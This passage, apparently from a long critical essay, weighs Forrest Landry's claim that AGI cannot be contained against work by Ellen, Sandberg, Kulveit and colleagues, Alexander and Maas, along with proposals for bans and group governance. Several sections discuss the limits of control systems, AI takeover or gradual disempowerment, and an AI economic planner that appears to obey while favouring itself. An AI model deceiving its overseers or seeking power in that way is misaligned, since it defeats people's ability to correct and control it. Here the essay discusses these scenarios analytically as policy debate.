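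Another reader suggested that copies of a well-designed AI could constantly check each other's software and shut down any that had changed. If that failed, the AI could move its factories to other planets, or see the danger coming and switch itself off. Ellen answered that checking for corrupted bits is much easier than recognizing harmful effects spread across a whole industrial system, and that the reader had assumed the conclusion by supposing the AI would stay well-designed. Ellen is right that the reader hasn't shown anyone can build such an AI, but Ellen's own argument requires showing that it is impossible.

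### The missing proof

Ellen's general argument is that a control system can detect and correct only some of a machine's effects, while selection acts on all of them. This explains why control is difficult, but not why it must fail, because a control system only needs to catch the effects that would kill people. A reader of one of these exchanges told Ellen that the claim seemed more asserted than proven.

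Others complained that Landry's writing uses words like "proof" and "theorem" in unusual senses, so outsiders can't check it. Ellen replied that Landry had reasoned in his own formal notation, that nobody had claimed a mathematical proof, and that they had since stopped using the word "proof". *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* calls for volunteers to turn the reasoning into mathematics and acknowledges that no such theorem exists yet.

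That project grew out of five conversations between Landry and Anders Sandberg, who is known for his research on existential risk. If an AGI's effects on the world were as hard to predict as the output of a hash function, which changes completely when its input changes slightly, a simpler control system could not tell in advance which of the AGI's actions would be deadly. Sandberg proposed studying this with a toy model, in which simple mathematical functions stand in for the AGI and the system meant to control it. The organizers hoped to draft at least one paper by the following April. Even if they succeeded, they would have shown only that AGI cannot be contained. They left the second half of Landry's argument, that AGI's effects would converge on conditions deadly to people, for later work.

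The theorem does not seem to have appeared. In June 2025, Landry and Sandberg were both on the programme of the *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville. Sandberg's talk was on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The event page from HΩ, the workshop's host, lists a forthcoming paper on the subject by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, without Landry. Ellen has cited Sandberg's involvement as a sign that Landry is no crank. That involvement is a fair reason to take the question seriously, but Sandberg can find the problem worth studying without accepting Landry's answer.

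### A similar argument without the certainty

Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry with a shorter argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after human interests, and those that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors. The effects reinforce each other, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence laws. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's intelligence or AIs plotting against people.

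This is close to Landry's economic decoupling, but Kulveit and colleagues present it as a serious risk and look for ways to reduce it. Their argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem or the melting point of silicon. People could lose control of their institutions even if the machines never harmed the environment, and they might keep control through laws and ownership even if no algorithm could certify an AI as safe. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He wants researchers from different disciplines to look for one, whereas Landry considers the search hopeless once AGI exists.

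## What Landry concludes about governance

Landry thinks engineers cannot keep AGI under control, and that the only remedy is for people to choose together not to start building it. On The Jim Rutt Show, he compared AGI to nuclear war in an old film, where the only way to win is to refuse to play.

Landry also believes that the automation of chipmaking and AI research has already started the process, so he cannot mean this quite literally. It makes more sense as advice to stop while people can still turn the machines off, before factories can build and repair machines without human help. But he expects the change to be too gradual for people to notice, so they may not know when that point is near.

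### Alexander's gardener

Alexander's diagnosis is similar, but his remedy is nearly the opposite. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he considers an authoritarian state that bans destructive competition within its borders, but he expects foreign rivals without such limits to outcompete it. He puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition everywhere.

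If Landry is right, nobody can build a Gardener, because no superintelligence would keep serving human values. Landry told Rutt that people such as Alexander had thought deeply about the risk but didn't know his arguments, and so gave others false confidence that things might work out.

Alexander's worry about foreign rivals also applies to Landry's position, because a country that gave up AGI would face the same rivals. Landry's position requires either that every country capable of building AGI give it up, or that the countries that do so can stop the rest. Alexander's plan doesn't require such an agreement, but its builders have to get the machine right the first time.

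### Taking the money out of decisions

At the end of the first interview, Rutt invited Landry to play Plato's philosopher king and say what people should do. Landry asked for a "non-transactional" way of making collective choices, in which nobody makes decisions for payment or private gain. He pointed out that government is separate from the church but not from business, and said the resulting incentives are partly to blame for existential risks.

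The separation of church and state rests on specific rules, such as a ban on religious tests for public office. Landry gave Rutt no equivalent rules for separating business from government. He might want anything from limits on campaign donations to a ban on officials joining companies they used to regulate. Such rules would do little about the military race. A government free of business influence would still fear its rivals' armies, and Rutt had argued that the threat of war alone would keep governments developing AI.

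In the second interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry traced the problem to the first cities. People can maintain relationships with only about 150 others, a limit known as Dunbar's number. In his account, hierarchy and transactions replaced personal care when settlements in Sumer outgrew that limit. Rutt dated the decisive change to about 1870, when markets and governments took over from face-to-face communities. Landry calls a group that runs on hierarchy and transactions an institution, and one whose members care about each other a community. He wants care to work among millions of people. He admits that nobody has ever achieved this, but says people have only recently learned enough psychology to try.

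Landry doesn't want to abolish markets. In Denizen's *Governance with Forrest Landry*, a podcast interview, he says that markets already depend on a great deal of cooperation that people overlook, such as contract law, and that a small shift in the balance between cooperation and competition can decide whether a society thrives or collapses. He would, however, scrap intellectual property so that everyone could learn about every invention. That is hard to reconcile with his aim of stopping AGI, which would require keeping at least some secrets. When Rutt asked him about combining different AI techniques, Landry declined to speculate because he didn't want to help anyone succeed.

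Landry is not against technology either. He thinks that giving it all up at once would abandon ecosystems that people have already damaged, and that machines should help repair them. His boldest example is building mountains in the North African desert to bring back rain. He also wants technology to help people notice their own biases rather than make choices for them. But as Landry points out, companies buy AI largely to make choices they would otherwise pay employees to make. AI that left those choices to people would therefore often be less profitable.

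### A farm for sixteen people

Landry's most detailed proposal is for very small groups. He described it in a late-1990s essay, listed as "On the Nature of Human Assembly" in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 153 Forrest Landry on Small Group Method* (2022). In the *Transcript of EP 153*, he explains that the method combines consensus, leadership and voting, each of which has a different weakness. Consensus leads to good decisions but takes a lot of talking. Leaders decide quickly but may serve themselves. Voting splits a group into winners and losers, and gives hidden power to whoever words the ballot.

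Rutt illustrated the method with sixteen people who run a farm together. They decide by consensus on their values, their membership, who will manage the crops, and what that manager may decide. The manager then acts without consulting everyone. If more than half of all the members lose confidence in the manager, they can vote to end the role, and the group goes back to consensus. Rutt called this vote a red button. The only other thing members can vote on is whether to pause a heated discussion. The people who lose a vote still have a say, because everyone has to agree on what happens next. Rutt noted the drawback that a single objector can block any change to the group's rules.

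Landry originally hoped to govern larger populations by building groups out of groups. He tried many versions and now calls this a dead end. He says the next workable design needs at least 200 people and that nobody has ever tried it. He explains the gap between 16 and 200 people with an analogy to evolution, in which mutations add up, survival multiplies their effects and sexual recombination compounds them exponentially. He thinks these pressures give people a preference for hierarchy that overwhelms any group assembled from smaller ones. He gave Rutt no calculation that derives the gap from these pressures.

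Rutt offered a possible counterexample: a shared workshop in Staunton with 80 or 90 members, where each craft has a guild that sends one representative to a governing council. Landry liked the sound of it but said the problems he had in mind might take thirty years to appear, and he wanted a design that could last a thousand years. This makes his claim about medium-sized groups very hard to test. There is no evidence yet for his claim about large groups, and a ban on AGI would need far more than 200 people to cooperate.

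### Asking better questions

Landry also works on Ephemeral Group Process (EGP). According to Life Itself's *Ephemeral Group Process*, which reproduces text from EGP's website, the method is for communities of 30 to 300 people. Participants rank a list of questions by interest, and software directs them to small groups that share a question. Landry recommends groups of five, joined by an "inquiry coach" who helps them ask questions instead of making statements.

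Each group starts with a base question and looks for branch questions, which people would have to answer before they could answer the base question. The farmers on Alexander's lake might start by asking how to keep the water clean, then ask how anyone would know whose filter was off. After 45 minutes to an hour, each group summarizes its best questions and saves a recording for the community's archive, and the members move on to new groups.

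Landry prefers questions because people become attached to their statements and feel attacked when someone disagrees. Nobody owns a question, so people with different views can examine it together. He compares this to combining signals from two telescopes six miles apart, which can reveal as much detail as one telescope six miles wide. Participants also look for questions they would be reassured to know decision-makers had asked. Someone who worries about spotted owls, for instance, would at least know that decision-makers had thought about owls.

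EGP doesn't produce decisions, and Landry calls it "just a component" of governance. It would not stop a fish farmer from disconnecting a filter to gain $299. It might do more in an assurance game, where people would cooperate if they knew that others wanted to. Landry told Denizen that coordination solves multipolar traps, but that the trust it requires is very hard to create and nobody has adequate tools for it. He said he and his colleagues had held EGP sessions a few times and improved the method as a result. That is far from enough to show that EGP can build trust between rival companies or countries.

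### Could an AI plan the economy?

Rutt thought AI might make social ownership work, because it could solve what he called the calculation problem. The economist Ludwig von Mises had argued a century earlier that central planners could not work out what an economy should produce. Landry replied on The Jim Rutt Show that this was the wrong problem. Socialist planning failed, he said, because people had strong incentives to turn it to their own advantage. Any system that reliably turns inputs into outputs has this weakness, since someone will eventually find the inputs that benefit them at everyone else's expense.

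Rutt called this a bit of a straw man. In his version, people would use some social process to set the goals, such as how much food and what choice of clothes they wanted next month, and the AI would only work out how to provide them. Landry answered with the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone who acts for others has different interests from theirs. An AI that controlled production could appear to follow instructions while favouring itself. Rutt said people would have to watch it closely. Technology, he said, would soon let them see what was happening minute by minute and step in if the system went wrong. Landry replied that being able to see everything is also a form of power, and asked who would have it. He compared the AI to a search engine whose results seem to serve the user but favour whoever paid for promotion.

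Landry's question is a good one, and one possible answer is to make the planner's records public, so that no small group would have special access to them. But the public might still be unable to understand the records, and Landry warned that the scope for corruption grows as AI becomes harder to understand.

His argument also applies to his own methods. He says that laws can be captured as easily as algorithms, and EGP relies on software to form the groups and on archivists to process the recordings. Someone also has to choose the first list of questions, much as someone words a ballot. If safeguards can prevent the capture of EGP, they might also prevent the capture of an economic planner. The stakes are much lower for EGP, though, because capturing an archive of questions does not give anyone control of a country's food supply.

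### Is there enough time?

Rutt liked Landry's vision but thought it would come too late. He guessed that at most a few hundred thousand people were working on this kind of cultural change, while he expected GPT-5 within a year and systems beyond imagination by 2027 or 2028. (OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.) He compared humanity to 12-year-olds who have found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic, and suggested that people might stop until they had grown up.

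Landry hoped people would close the gap between what they can do and what they should do. He suggested learning from those who already live by such values, and giving indigenous people a say in decisions about ecosystems. Rutt replied that none of this would be close to finished by 2028. Landry then said that people will rise up if they suffer enough, but that this might come too late if a totalitarian state had taken over first. He therefore wanted people to become more afraid of what they were losing.

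This largely concedes Rutt's point. Landry could have answered that the process he fears most takes hundreds of years, so a cultural change that took fifty might still arrive in time. But people would have to remain able to turn the machines off for those fifty years, while depending on them more and more. Landry also accepts that an AI might start seeking power for itself, perhaps within a decade or two, in which case fifty years would be far too long.

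Landry's more practical, short-term proposal is for people to learn his arguments and post excerpts for anyone who cares about their children, their job or whether their life means anything. Investors who hope to get rich from AGI may be hard to persuade, but most voters have no such stake and could press governments to act long before anyone rebuilds civilization around care.

### Why wouldn't competition defeat a ban?

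Landry says that people cannot hold the machines back for ever because every barrier is imperfect and competition weakens it. A ban on AGI would be a barrier too, and the same companies and armies would have reasons to break it. Even if the chance of a breach were one in a thousand each year, the ban would have a 39 per cent chance of failing within 500 years.

People can even support restraint for competitive reasons. Shortly before the second interview, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Rutt signed it, although he didn't expect a pause. He told Landry that he wanted open-source developers to catch up while the big companies paused.

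Landry could reply that he wants to remove the motive for breaking a ban, so that people would not have to resist it for ever. Care might remove it in Alexander's lake example, where farmers who valued their neighbours' money enough would keep their filters on. But companies that cared less would still tend to outgrow the others, as the rats who gave up art did. Almost everyone would have to care, or someone would have to restrain those who didn't, and the proposals Landry made to Rutt include neither inspectors nor penalties.

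Landry's collaborator Remmelt Ellen defends a ban in two lists written for a friend in AI safety who didn't think anyone could stop AGI without a world government and mass surveillance. In one list, Ellen argues that people can coordinate with each other much more easily than with AGI, because they share an evolutionary history and need the same conditions to live. Some people object that a single reckless group could build AGI anyway. Ellen answers that if people can't coordinate to prevent that, they certainly can't coordinate to control the machines afterwards.

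This reply is stronger than it first looks, because people can restore a ban after someone breaks it. Inspectors who discover an illegal project can shut it down as long as its machines still depend on people. If they caught nine out of ten breaches in time, the chance of failure over 500 years would fall from 39 per cent to about 5 per cent. But Ellen shows at most that a ban is easier than controlling AGI, and both might still be too hard.

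The other list gives reasons to think that stopping AGI is hard but possible. Ellen quotes Katja Grace as saying that the world builds hardly any of the technologies it could, and has held back some valuable ones over concerns about safety or ethics. A reader objected that even a 1 per cent chance of enormous benefits would keep most people in favour of AI. Ellen still thought it was worth trying, but agreed that slowing progress by more than half in the next few years was very unlikely.

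The best evidence in the list comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who has collected cases of countries and companies holding back from technologies that many people thought inevitable. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas suspects that there are many more such cases, because people forget the weapons that countries didn't build.

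These cases are evidence against the idea that competition always prevails over restraint, but few of them resemble a ban on AGI. Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave up the idea, but several built them. That level of restraint would not be enough if a single AGI project could be fatal. Countries left radiological weapons and Teller's giant bomb unbuilt, but neither would have been much use in a war, whereas AGI could bring both profit and military power.

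Maas doesn't claim that restraint would be easy or the best policy for AI. Restraint has often worked when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money during that time, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI. One of his examples is a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept most foreigners out of the country. Japan began to rearm in earnest after American warships arrived in 1853, much as Alexander would have predicted.
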